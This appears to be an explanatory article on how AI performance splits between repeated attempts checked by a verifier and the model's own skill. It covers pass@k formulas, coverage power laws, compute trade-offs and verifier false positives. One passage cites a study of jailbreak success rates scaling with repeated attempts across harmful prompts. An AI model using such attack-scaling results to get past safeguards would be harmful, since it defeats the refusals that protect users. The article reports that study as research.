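# How much AI capability comes from search against a verifier and how much from model skill

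## What counts as search and what counts as skill

In search against a verifier, an AI system produces many candidate answers and an automatic check picks out one that works. Model skill is how likely the model is to produce a right answer in the first place. Most AI systems that write software or prove theorems use both, and researchers disagree about which contributes more. This matters in practice because developers pay for skill mostly once, during training, while search costs money for every problem and works only where someone has built a reliable check.

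### Proposer, verifier, selection

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, includes a sample task about fixing a website that lets people log in when they leave the password field empty. Two tests check the fix by submitting an empty password and a missing one, both of which the site must reject. Suppose a programmer asks a language model for twenty different repairs, runs the tests on each, and keeps one that passes. The model is the *proposer*, each repair is an *attempt*, the tests are the *verifier*, and using the test results to choose one of the twenty repairs is *selection*. The *harness* is the program that gives the model the task, runs the tests and stops the process.

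A repair that locked everyone out would pass both tests. Real test suites guard against this by also rerunning the tests that passed before the repair. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from public Python projects, a repair counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

The login tests give a pass or a fail. Other verifiers give a score, such as a program's running time. The usual way to select by score is *best-of-N*, which means making N attempts and keeping the one with the best score.

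*Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt is correct. *Coverage*, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) separates coverage from precision, which is how often a system can identify the correct attempts among those it generates. A proof checker identifies them automatically, so coverage equals the success rate. Without such a tool, coverage is only an upper limit on the success rate, because the system may not be able to tell which attempt is correct.

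All these numbers depend on the *budget*, meaning how much the search is allowed to use, and models can rank differently depending on the unit it is measured in. When Brown and colleagues ran three models on a smaller version of SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out ahead if the budget is counted in attempts, but DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a weaker and much cheaper model, came out ahead if it is counted in dollars. With one attempt per problem, Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51 in total and GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. DeepSeek solved 29.6% with five attempts per problem, for about $11.

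### How attempts add up

If an attempt succeeds with chance p, it fails with chance 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with chance (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with chance

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average (p = 0.001) almost always fails on a single attempt. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance is below 100% because some runs of 1,000 contain two or three successes and others contain none. With 3,000 attempts, it rises to 95%.

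For small p the expression is very close to 1 − e^(−pk), so only the product pk matters. Making a model ten times as likely to be right on each attempt raises the chance of success about as much as allowing ten times as many attempts. Because skill and search are multiplied, neither can make up for a zero in the other.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. A model that scores 50% pass@1 on a benchmark may always solve half the problems and never the rest, in which case more attempts add nothing. If it instead has an even chance on every problem, ten attempts at each would solve 99.9% of them.

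Plugging in an estimate of p also gives misleading results when there are few attempts. One success in ten attempts suggests p = 0.1, which gives 41% for five attempts. But five attempts drawn at random from those ten include the successful one half the time, so 50% is the better estimate. With C correct attempts out of N, the estimate for k attempts is 1 − (N−C choose k)/(N choose k). Brown and colleagues use this version, and Microsoft's *Scoring Functions*, the documentation of a testing tool, keeps the simple formula only for comparison.

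### Finding and checking

Search is useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. This difference in difficulty is called the *generator-verifier gap*, and a result from July 2026 shows how wide it can be. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture was that a map built from polynomials is reversible if a certain determinant of the map is a nonzero constant. The counterexample fits on three lines, and a short calculation shows that its determinant is −2 and that it sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Yet the mathematician Terence Tao, in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), judged that brute force was highly unlikely to find it, because more than a thousand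 coefficients have to cancel at once and a searcher has far fewer free numbers to adjust.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can serve as a generator if you propose candidates and test each one until something passes. Finding an answer then differs from checking one by the amount of computation the search takes. Whether we can avoid that search in general is the P versus NP question in computer science.

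Checking an answer can be harder than finding one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of networks. Producing two networks with different structure is trivial, but deciding whether an arbitrary pair differs in structure is much harder. Finding an answer gets easier as the number of right answers grows, because one is enough, but a checker has to deal with every borderline case.

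The evidence mostly suggests that language models are better at checking solutions than at producing them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded their own solutions to hard mathematics problems step by step, and human annotators provided the reference grades. On all but a few problems, the share of steps the models graded correctly was higher than the share they had got right. A model that approved every step it had written would score exactly the share it had got right, so the result shows that the models catch some of their errors, not that they check reliably.

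### Who does the discovering

On one simple view, the verifier deserves the credit for discoveries, because most of the model's guesses are bad and the verifier picks out the good ones. Tao, in a social media post of December 2025, suggested treating current tools as a "stochastic generator" of sometimes clever outputs, especially useful when strict verification filters out the failures. Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher on automated planning, argued in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that models should supply ideas and leave certification to an external verifier, because models checking their own work both accept wrong solutions and reject right ones.

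In the interview *Terence Tao* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered Kepler as a historical parallel. Kepler spent some twenty years trying out relations between the planets' orbits, some of them based on Platonic solids and musical harmonies, and he made progress because he could test them against Tycho Brahe's observations. Tao replied that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless and that verification is now the bottleneck.

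*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) uses language models only to supply candidate terms for scientific equations, and an external search picks the set of terms that fits the data. On a benchmark of 239 problems, the method reached 73.2% accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, compared with 49.2% for the best earlier method. Replacing the small model with the much stronger DeepSeek-V4 raised accuracy by less than four percentage points.

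The opposite view is that search adds almost nothing unless the model proposing answers is already close to a solution, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.9 produces the whole proof about 1.5% of the time, so 200 attempts will very probably yield one. At 0.5 per step, the chance is about one in a trillion per attempt. Brown and colleagues note that a model which gives some probability to every possible text would eventually solve every problem if given unlimited attempts. But the eight Pythia models they tried solved no programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts each, perhaps because their training data contained relatively little code. The Jacobian counterexample also fits this view, because checking it was quick but there first had to be a candidate to check.

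Both camps can accept the formula, and they disagree mostly about the size of p on the problems they have in mind. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the same line of planning research, supports both positions. It argues that with a sound verifier, a system needs only a generator able to produce guesses for the domain, but also that the generator's quality limits such systems. In the experiments, OpenAI's o1 seemed to benefit more from the verifier's feedback than earlier models had, though in some domains a smaller, cheaper model in a loop did as well or better.

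Money limits the number of attempts, k, but the chance that each attempt succeeds, p, can be arbitrarily small. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, made up to a million attempts per problem, which is exceptional for a language model. Search on that scale can perhaps make up for a p of one in a million, but a weak model's p on a long problem is far lower.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which people on both sides like to cite, names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale arbitrarily with computing power. Sutton favoured both over human knowledge that researchers build in by hand. The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, and the later success in Go combined search with a judgement of positions that the program had learned by playing itself. A language model's skill comes from learning, so Sutton's argument supports both skill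 and search.

### Search inside a single attempt

So far we have treated each attempt as a single guess, with search happening between attempts and skill within them. This division doesn't hold for reasoning models, which can also search within an attempt. They write a long chain of thought before they answer, and in it they try an approach, find fault with it and go back. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) defines backtracking as a move from one state of the reasoning to an earlier one, and treats separate attempts as a shallow form of backtracking.

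*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) treats a solution as a sequence of n steps. After a failed try, the model marks one step as the mistake and becomes less likely to take it again from the same point. If it marks the earliest wrong step often enough, the steps that would have followed it also become less likely, and the number of tries needed grows only polynomially with n. Independent attempts can need exponentially many. The advantage disappears if the model catches only mistakes in the second half of the solution, because the chance of a correct first step is unchanged even after 2^(n/2) failed tries.

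*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three models on a 2025 mathematics competition and found that separate attempts with a majority vote did better than successive attempts that built on earlier ones. Whichever method works better, a benchmark counts a whole chain of thought as one attempt, even if the model tries several solutions within it. A reasoning model's pass@1 is therefore partly a measure of search, with the model's own judgement as the verifier.

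A single attempt can include even more steps when the model is an agent, meaning that it uses tools over many steps. An agent repairing the login page can write its own test, see it fail, edit the code and rerun the test before submitting a solution. Brown and colleagues counted each whole session of this kind as one attempt in their SWE-bench experiments. The solver and the verifier can also be the same model. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) trains a single model both to solve programming problems and to write the tests that rank its own solutions.

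*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in giving the search to the model. It describes the usual discovery system as a search algorithm, a proposer and an evaluator, then has a coding agent do the search algorithm's job. The agent chooses which earlier candidates to look at, runs its own experiments and decides when to start afresh. Only the evaluator, on a separate server, is outside the agent's control. In this design a better model also improves the search, so an experimenter can no longer change one while holding the other fixed.

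A model's skill may itself come from earlier search, since developers train models on attempts that passed a verifier. The most workable convention is probably to count whatever happens between attempts under an external verifier as search, count the rest as the combined skill of the model and its harness, and report how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) each attempt used. The token count then at least includes the search inside an attempt.

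### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement about search and skill comes from answering one of three questions with evidence about another: what a system can do at a given budget, what caused a particular success, and what explains improvement over time.

Measuring capability at a fixed budget doesn't require separating search from skill. An evaluator sets a limit on dollars or tokens and measures performance within it, as in the comparison of DeepSeek with Sonnet.

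It is harder to say how much search and skill each contributed to a success. In the one-in-a-thousand problem, cutting the attempts from 1,000 to one lowers the chance of success from 63% to 0.1%. Keeping the 1,000 attempts but using a model for which p is zero lowers it to zero. Success requires both parts, so dividing the credit into percentages makes no more sense than asking how much of a field's area is due to its length. An experimenter can still replace one part and measure the loss, but the result depends on the replacement. A slightly weaker model and a random generator will give very different losses.

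Search can be necessary for nearly every success without explaining any of the improvement over time. Suppose a laboratory allows 1,000 attempts per problem in each of two years, and p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, rises from 0.00001 to 0.001. The success rate then rises from 1% to 63%. Nearly every success in the second year required search, but the improvement came entirely from the higher p, because the number of attempts stayed the same.

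Attempts to divide real improvement between search and skill disagree, partly because they hold different things fixed. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model that Anthropic presumably trained it from. On the hardest level of the MATH mathematics benchmark, the newer model scored 6 percentage points higher with the same number of tokens, and gained another 28 points when it reasoned for up to thirty times as long. Across three benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63% to 92% of the gain.

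In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured progress with the cost of running the benchmark held fixed. Progress on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was then about half as fast as the headline rate, but rising costs mattered much less for competition mathematics, where Ord's share had been the highest. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Ord studied a single step, from a model without long reasoning to one with it, while Gundlach and colleagues followed many models from April 2024 to November 2025, when the price of a token also changed.

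Some longer reasoning reflects larger tasks rather than more search. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026), argues that a bigger task takes a model more tokens just as it takes a person more hours. He would count as inference scaling only a rise in cost relative to what a human would charge for the same task. He suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on such a rise, but this is a conjecture, since his graphs use invented data.

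Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. Epoch AI lists as one cause of the overall decline that developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, so models can learn to do by skill what took a long and costly search a year earlier.

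## How success grows with the number of attempts

As tokens get cheaper, a developer can afford more attempts at each problem. In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured how much the extra attempts help, and most later work on the question starts from their measurements.

The experiments used five sets of problems: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), MATH problems restated for the Lean proof checker (MiniF2F-MATH), programming contests (CodeContests), and bug reports (SWE-bench Lite). On the first four, two Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt took more compute, the limit was 250 attempts per problem.

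DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Weaker models gained far more in relative terms. With 10,000 attempts instead of one, Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and the tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. The MATH result assumes that a correct answer is always recognized when the model produces one, and ordinary ways of choosing an answer solve far fewer problems.

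On many of the curves, coverage rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in attempts. Brown and colleagues fitted them with an exponentiated power law,

coverage ≈ e^(−C·k^(−s)),

where C and s are positive constants, estimated separately for each model and benchmark. C sets the coverage at one attempt, and s sets how fast coverage improves. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has C = 1.84 and s = 0.21. At five attempts it gives 27%, close to the measured 29.6%. The law fits less well elsewhere, most obviously on MiniF2F-MATH.

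When success rate was plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, the curves for models from the same family had nearly the same shape, but those of better models lay further to the left. To reach any given success rate, a weaker model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of the attempts a better model needed. We would expect this if the better model's p were higher by about the same factor on every problem.

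### Why the average improves slowly

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. If p is 0.01, the chance of failure is 37% after 100 attempts, 13% after 200 and 0.004% after 1,000. Benchmark averages improve much more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced the difference to a small number of problems that the model hardly ever solves. Once the model has solved the rest, these problems account for nearly all the remaining failures.

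The table shows the chance of at least one success on three hypothetical problems, which a model solves with probability 0.5, 0.01 and 0.0001 per attempt.

| Attempts | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 | Mean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 9.5% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

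Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 15 to 20 percentage points to the mean success rate, much as in the measured curves. Applying the single-problem formula to the mean one-attempt rate of 17% would give 84% after ten attempts, but the true figure is 37%.

At 100,000 attempts, mean coverage is above 99.99% and the slow climb is over, because the benchmark has no harder problem left. For the climb to continue, there must always be some still harder problems, in the right proportions. A Beta distribution describes such a mix. Suppose p varies across problems with a density proportional to p^(a−1)·(1−p)^(b−1), where a small a means many problems with p near zero. The mean failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k:

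mean failure = (1/B(a, b)) · ∫₀¹ (1−p)^k · p^(a−1) · (1−p)^(b−1) dp.

Here B(a, b) is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. Multiplying the density by (1−p)^k only changes the exponent b − 1 to b + k − 1, so the integral equals B(a, b + k). In terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to fractions, this gives

mean failure = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b) = [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] · [Γ(b+k)/Γ(a+b+k)].

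For large k, the second ratio approaches k^(−a), so

mean failure ≈ [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] · k^(−a).

This is a power law, even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. If all values of p are equally common (a = b = 1), the mean failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), so doubling the attempts roughly halves it. If a = 0.2, halving it takes 32 times as many attempts. The power law arises because the problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and the share of such problems shrinks in proportion to k^(−a). When coverage is close to 100%, the curve Brown and colleagues fitted has the same form, with s in place of a.

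Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law if and only if the density near zero behaves like a power of p. They compared the theory with the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems and with data on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. For most models, the average over 159 harmful prompts followed a power law, but Llama 3 8B's failures to comply fell faster than any power law. Attackers had succeeded against it on every prompt within the budget, so there was no tail of very hard prompts.

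They also found that the failure rate on each individual problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but this is weak evidence that attempts are independent. The standard estimator computes a problem's whole curve from how many of its attempts were correct, so the curve is nearly exponential regardless of the order in which the successes came.

By the same mathematics, after k failed attempts the chance that the next one succeeds is a/(a + b + k). The chance falls because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. With a = 0.3 and b = 1, it is 23% on the first attempt and 0.03% after 1,000 failures. Someone who planned a budget from the 23% figure would keep making attempts long after they had little chance of success.

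It is less clear why benchmarks have a tail of this kind. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems of varied difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to pursue tidy patterns. If so, the exponent a depends on both the model and the benchmark, and may not carry over to other problems. Training can also change the tail. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies a simple linear model in which better training thins the tail, so the benefit of further attempts depends on the amount of prior training.

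### Forecasting coverage from few attempts

Running ten thousand attempts per problem is expensive, and a company with hundreds of millions of users may want to know what happens after many more. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict coverage at up to 1,000 attempts per problem using 1 to 100.

The usual way to predict coverage at large k had been to compute it at several small values of k, plot it on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. The plotted points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent observations, and the extended line can exceed 100%. The failure rate may also be the sum of two power laws, a large one that shrinks quickly as k grows and a small one that shrinks slowly. A small sample would then show mainly the large term, although the small one determines the failure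 rate at large k.

Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem, choosing the a and b that make the observed counts most likely. They also give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. Coverage at 1,000 attempts is almost the same whether a problem has p = 0.25 or p = 0.75, so further attempts on easy problems are mostly wasted. Their forecasts were closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem than those of the earlier methods. They could not test success rates below about one in 10,000, and they warn that laboratories may need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts.

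The exponentiated power law extrapolates fairly well over shorter ranges. Brown, who was also lead author on the 2024 measurements, used 1,000 attempts to forecast coverage at 10,000 in a 2025 thesis, *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*. The mean error was 2.53% without MiniF2F-MATH and 3.84% with it.

These forecasts depend on assumptions about problems that the model has not yet solved. Sixteen attempts will almost always fail on a problem whose chance of success per attempt is p = 0.001 or p = 0.00001, but 1,000 attempts will probably solve the first and hardly ever the second. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that results from n attempts per problem determine coverage for up to n attempts but generally not beyond, however many problems the benchmark has. They construct two mixes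 of problem difficulty that give identical results at 64 attempts per problem, though as the number of attempts k grows further, the failure rate keeps falling as 1/(k + 1) in one mix and eventually falls exponentially in the other.

They then applied this to the data of Brown and colleagues. With 16 attempts per problem, the data were consistent with a range of failure rates at 1,000 attempts. The highest rate in that range was 1.5 times the lowest in the best of four cases, and over 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. With 64 attempts, the range for MATH narrowed to about 3%. These calculations leave out the ordinary noise of a small benchmark, so a real evaluation would be less precise, but they suggest that somewhat more attempts per problem can narrow the range a great deal.

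The Beta distribution can also be the wrong shape. On GSM8K, Singh and Singh found that it understated the remaining failure by a factor of at least 85. Essentially all of that failure came from one problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve probably can't represent one isolated hard problem. The absolute error was small, because the remaining failure was only about 0.2% at 1,000 attempts.

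### Selection measured in bits

Because the success rate p and the number of attempts k are multiplied, their logarithms add, so we can measure the selection needed for a success in bits, as log2(1/p). A success rate of 1 in 1,000 requires about 10 bits, and each doubling of the number of attempts supplies one more bit. AlphaCode's million attempts per problem supply about 20 bits, and a billion would supply about 30.

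These numbers look tiny next to the bits needed to specify an answer. Suppose the answer is a 500-token program and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Specifying one program among all possible strings of that length takes 500 × log2(100,000), or about 8,300 bits. If the model needed 1,000 attempts, a naive split would be 10 bits from search and the other 8,290 from the model.

This overstates the model's share, because the task did not require that particular program. Renaming the variables or rewording the comments would leave the program working. If a 50-token program is enough, the other 450 tokens can be a comment containing almost anything. That makes so many strings valid solutions that selecting one of them takes at most about 830 bits rather than 8,300.

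Random strings of tokens are also a poor baseline, because nobody would search that way and even a weak language model writes mostly grammatical code. Comparing two models on the same problem is more informative. If a new model raises p from 0.00001 to 0.001, it needs a hundredth of the attempts, a saving of 6.6 bits of search.

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a universal search method that runs all possible programs side by side. A program ℓ bits long gets a 2^(−ℓ) share of the computing time. If it finds and checks an answer in t steps, the whole search takes about 2^ℓ·t steps, so each additional bit doubles the search time. Levin search therefore favours short programs, whereas a language model is more likely to generate programs that resemble its training data, so it may need very little search to find a long but familiar one.

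In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses bits to measure how good a result is. He ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and takes log2 of the inverse. If one outcome in a million is at least as good, the process exerted about 20 bits of optimization power. By this definition, all working programs count as equally good, so 8,300 bits would be the wrong figure for our example.

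Yudkowsky's measure still depends on how one weights the possible outcomes, as his essay acknowledges. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, compares the result with a default distribution, the outcomes expected if the optimiser did not act. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that his measure does not account for the number of trials. A system that succeeds at once gets the same score as one that needs a million attempts if their results are equally good. For separating skill from search, log2(1/p) is more useful because it measures how much search the model needs to succeed.

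### Many attempts from a smaller model

A developer can spend the same computation on one answer from a large model or on several from a small one. In 2024, Snell and colleagues showed that extra computation when answering can make up for a smaller model. According to Brown, they used up to 512 parallel attempts on MATH and tried both search against a verifier and repeated revision of an answer. Around the same time, Hassid and colleagues found that taking more attempts from a smaller model can work better for coding tasks.

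Brown and colleagues compared their two Llama models at equal compute, measured in arithmetic operations. The 8-billion-parameter model always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests.

The product pk suggests why the answer varies. The larger model uses roughly nine times as much compute per token, so on hard problems the smaller model is more likely to succeed with the same compute if its p is more than about a ninth of the larger model's. Suppose the larger model gets each step right with probability 0.95 and the smaller one with probability 0.90. On a 10-step solution, the larger model is 1.7 times as likely to succeed per attempt, so the smaller one does better for the same compute. At 40 steps the ratio is 8.7, and the two are about even. At 100 steps the larger model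 is over 200 times as likely to succeed, and the smaller model's extra attempts can't make up the difference. Contest programs are probably harder to get entirely right than the short answers in GSM8K and MATH, which would explain the CodeContests result.

If users will make many attempts, a developer may also want to train the model differently. The Chinchilla scaling law, a standard guide to training, predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds the number of attempts to that formula. The best choice is then a smaller model trained on more data than the original formula recommends, because a smaller model uses less compute on each attempt.

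### One long run or ten short ones

A developer running an agent can also use a fixed number of tokens on one long run or divide them among several shorter ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

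The benchmarks were FrontierMath, TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) and HealthBench (medical conversations). The table gives the models' average success rate when they spent the whole budget on one run and when they split it among ten. The ten runs counted as a success if at least one succeeded. The last column gives the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

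| Benchmark | Total budget, tokens | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs better from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

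Splitting a token budget across several runs helps once each run has enough tokens to make useful progress. An exam question needs relatively few, but an agent working on software may need millions before it has anything to submit. Part of the HealthBench gain comes from the scoring. McFadyen and colleagues counted a score above the median as a success, so by construction a single run succeeds about half the time, and the best of ten runs is much more likely to succeed.

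On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget into shorter runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though the test had only twelve problems. Newer models seem to make better use of a long run, which is itself partly a search.

In this comparison, an agent could submit up to 999 answers in a single run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct. In half the runs, the agent was told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit raised success by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 without it. Feedback made less difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points, perhaps because an agent working on code can run its own tests.

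The benefit of a longer run also varies. Raising the token limit on FrontierMath from the usual 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, where evaluators already allow up to about 16 million tokens, raising the limit to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

The study also found that newer models solved tasks that older ones could not, and that on most benchmarks they succeeded in a larger share of repeated runs. They did not reduce the number of tokens used per solved task as consistently. Most of the progress between model generations was therefore a higher p per run.

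### Repeated mistakes and lucky guesses

The formulas assume that every attempt at a problem has the same chance of success, regardless of the other attempts' results. Separate samples from one model with one prompt meet this condition, but they also share the model's misconceptions. If the model always misreads a question, p is zero and more samples won't help. Brown and colleagues got variety only from the randomness in choosing each token. AlphaCode also varied the tags in its prompts, which makes the model more likely to try different approaches.

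Attempts that build on earlier ones are not independent, and the method of Kazdan and colleagues explicitly excludes them. In the runs that McFadyen and colleagues studied, agents often repeated an answer that had already failed. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the agent kept repeating itself, not because it ran out of tokens. An agent allowed 999 submissions may therefore make only a few different attempts.

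Correlation between attempts could even make coverage rise slowly by itself. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) derives similar curves by assuming either a mixture of easy and hard problems or attempts that overlap. The shape of an average curve is therefore not enough to identify the cause. For independent samples, varying difficulty is the natural explanation, but for agents that revise their own answers, both probably matter.

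Coverage can also rise because the model guesses. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000 and every such number is equally likely, random guessing has a 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 attempts and is almost certain to find it within 10,000. GSM8K and MATH check only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as a solution.

To check for guessing, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's GSM8K solutions that had reached the expected answer. The reasoning was valid in 96 of them. Of the 15 solutions to problems that the model solved in at most 10% of its attempts, 11 had valid reasoning, and three of the other four were for a single problem with an error in the answer key. Guessing therefore explains little of that model's GSM8K coverage.

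The check did not cover MATH or the much smaller models. Pythia-160M, which went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, has a fiftieth as many parameters as the Llama model in the check. Like the other Pythia models, it solved nothing on CodeContests, where guessing hardly helps because a program has to give the right output for a whole set of inputs. Its limited training on code may partly explain that result, but a good deal of the 57% could well be correct guesses.

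## How errors in the verifier limit what search can deliver

Lucky guesses are one example of a wider problem. Most verifiers accept some wrong answers. Each extra attempt gives the model another chance to produce one, and coverage curves don't account for this risk.

### How often an accepted answer is right

Suppose each attempt is right with probability p. The verifier accepts every right answer, but it also accepts a share f of the wrong ones, which is its *false positive rate*. The chance that an attempt is right and passes is p, and the chance that it is wrong and passes is (1 − p)f. If the system submits the first answer that passes, the chance that this answer is right is

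p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. Making more attempts raises the chance that some answer passes, but it does not change the chance that a passing answer is right. The table gives that chance for several values of p and f.

| | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 71% | 96% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| p = 0.01 | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
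| p = 0.001 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

If a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, about 4% of the answers it accepts are wrong on a problem that the model solves one time in five, and 91% are wrong on a problem that it solves one time in a thousand. The odds that an accepted answer is right are p/(1 − p) times 1/f, where p is the model's success rate per attempt and f is the verifier's false positive rate. When p is small, a problem ten times as hard therefore needs a tenth of the false positive rate to keep the same odds. Gains in skill and in verification multiply each other, just as gains in skill and in the number of attempts do. The one-in-a-thousand problem requires roughly 10 bits of selection, but a verifier with f = 1% can supply only log2(100), or 6.6, no matter how many attempts it checks.

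*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the success rate for a limited number of attempts, which is the formula above times the chance that at least one attempt passes the verifier. With p = 0.001 and f = 1%, the success rate is 6% after 100 attempts and levels off at 9%. With a perfect verifier, it would be 9.5% after 100 attempts and would keep rising. With N attempts, false positives lower the success rate by at most N × f, so they matter little when N is small.

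A real verifier's false positive rate varies from problem to problem. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests against the few public tests that come with each problem. On most problems the tests accepted no wrong programs, but on a few they accepted many. The ceiling therefore limits search severely on some problems and hardly at all on others, so a forecast based on the average f can be poor.

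Some systems keep every answer that passes instead of submitting just one. If each attempt has probability p of producing a genuine discovery and f of producing a false one that passes, N attempts yield about N × p genuine discoveries and N × f false ones. The false ones therefore come to outnumber the genuine ones as genuine discoveries get rarer. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI discovery, calls this the contamination trap. It adds that a system will also repeat its errors if it bases new candidates on the answers it has kept.

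### Weaker models and incomplete tests

To find out how many accepted programs are wrong, an experimenter needs a better check than the verifier. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the tests in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks with a few tests each, as the verifier. It used HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to the same tasks, to judge whether accepted programs were correct. Most models made at least 200 attempts at each task.

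The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, a small model, wrote a function that also cut off everything after the decimal point, and it passed because the original tests used only whole numbers. For several weaker models, even the programs that passed were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so more attempts can't raise their accuracy to GPT-4o's level.

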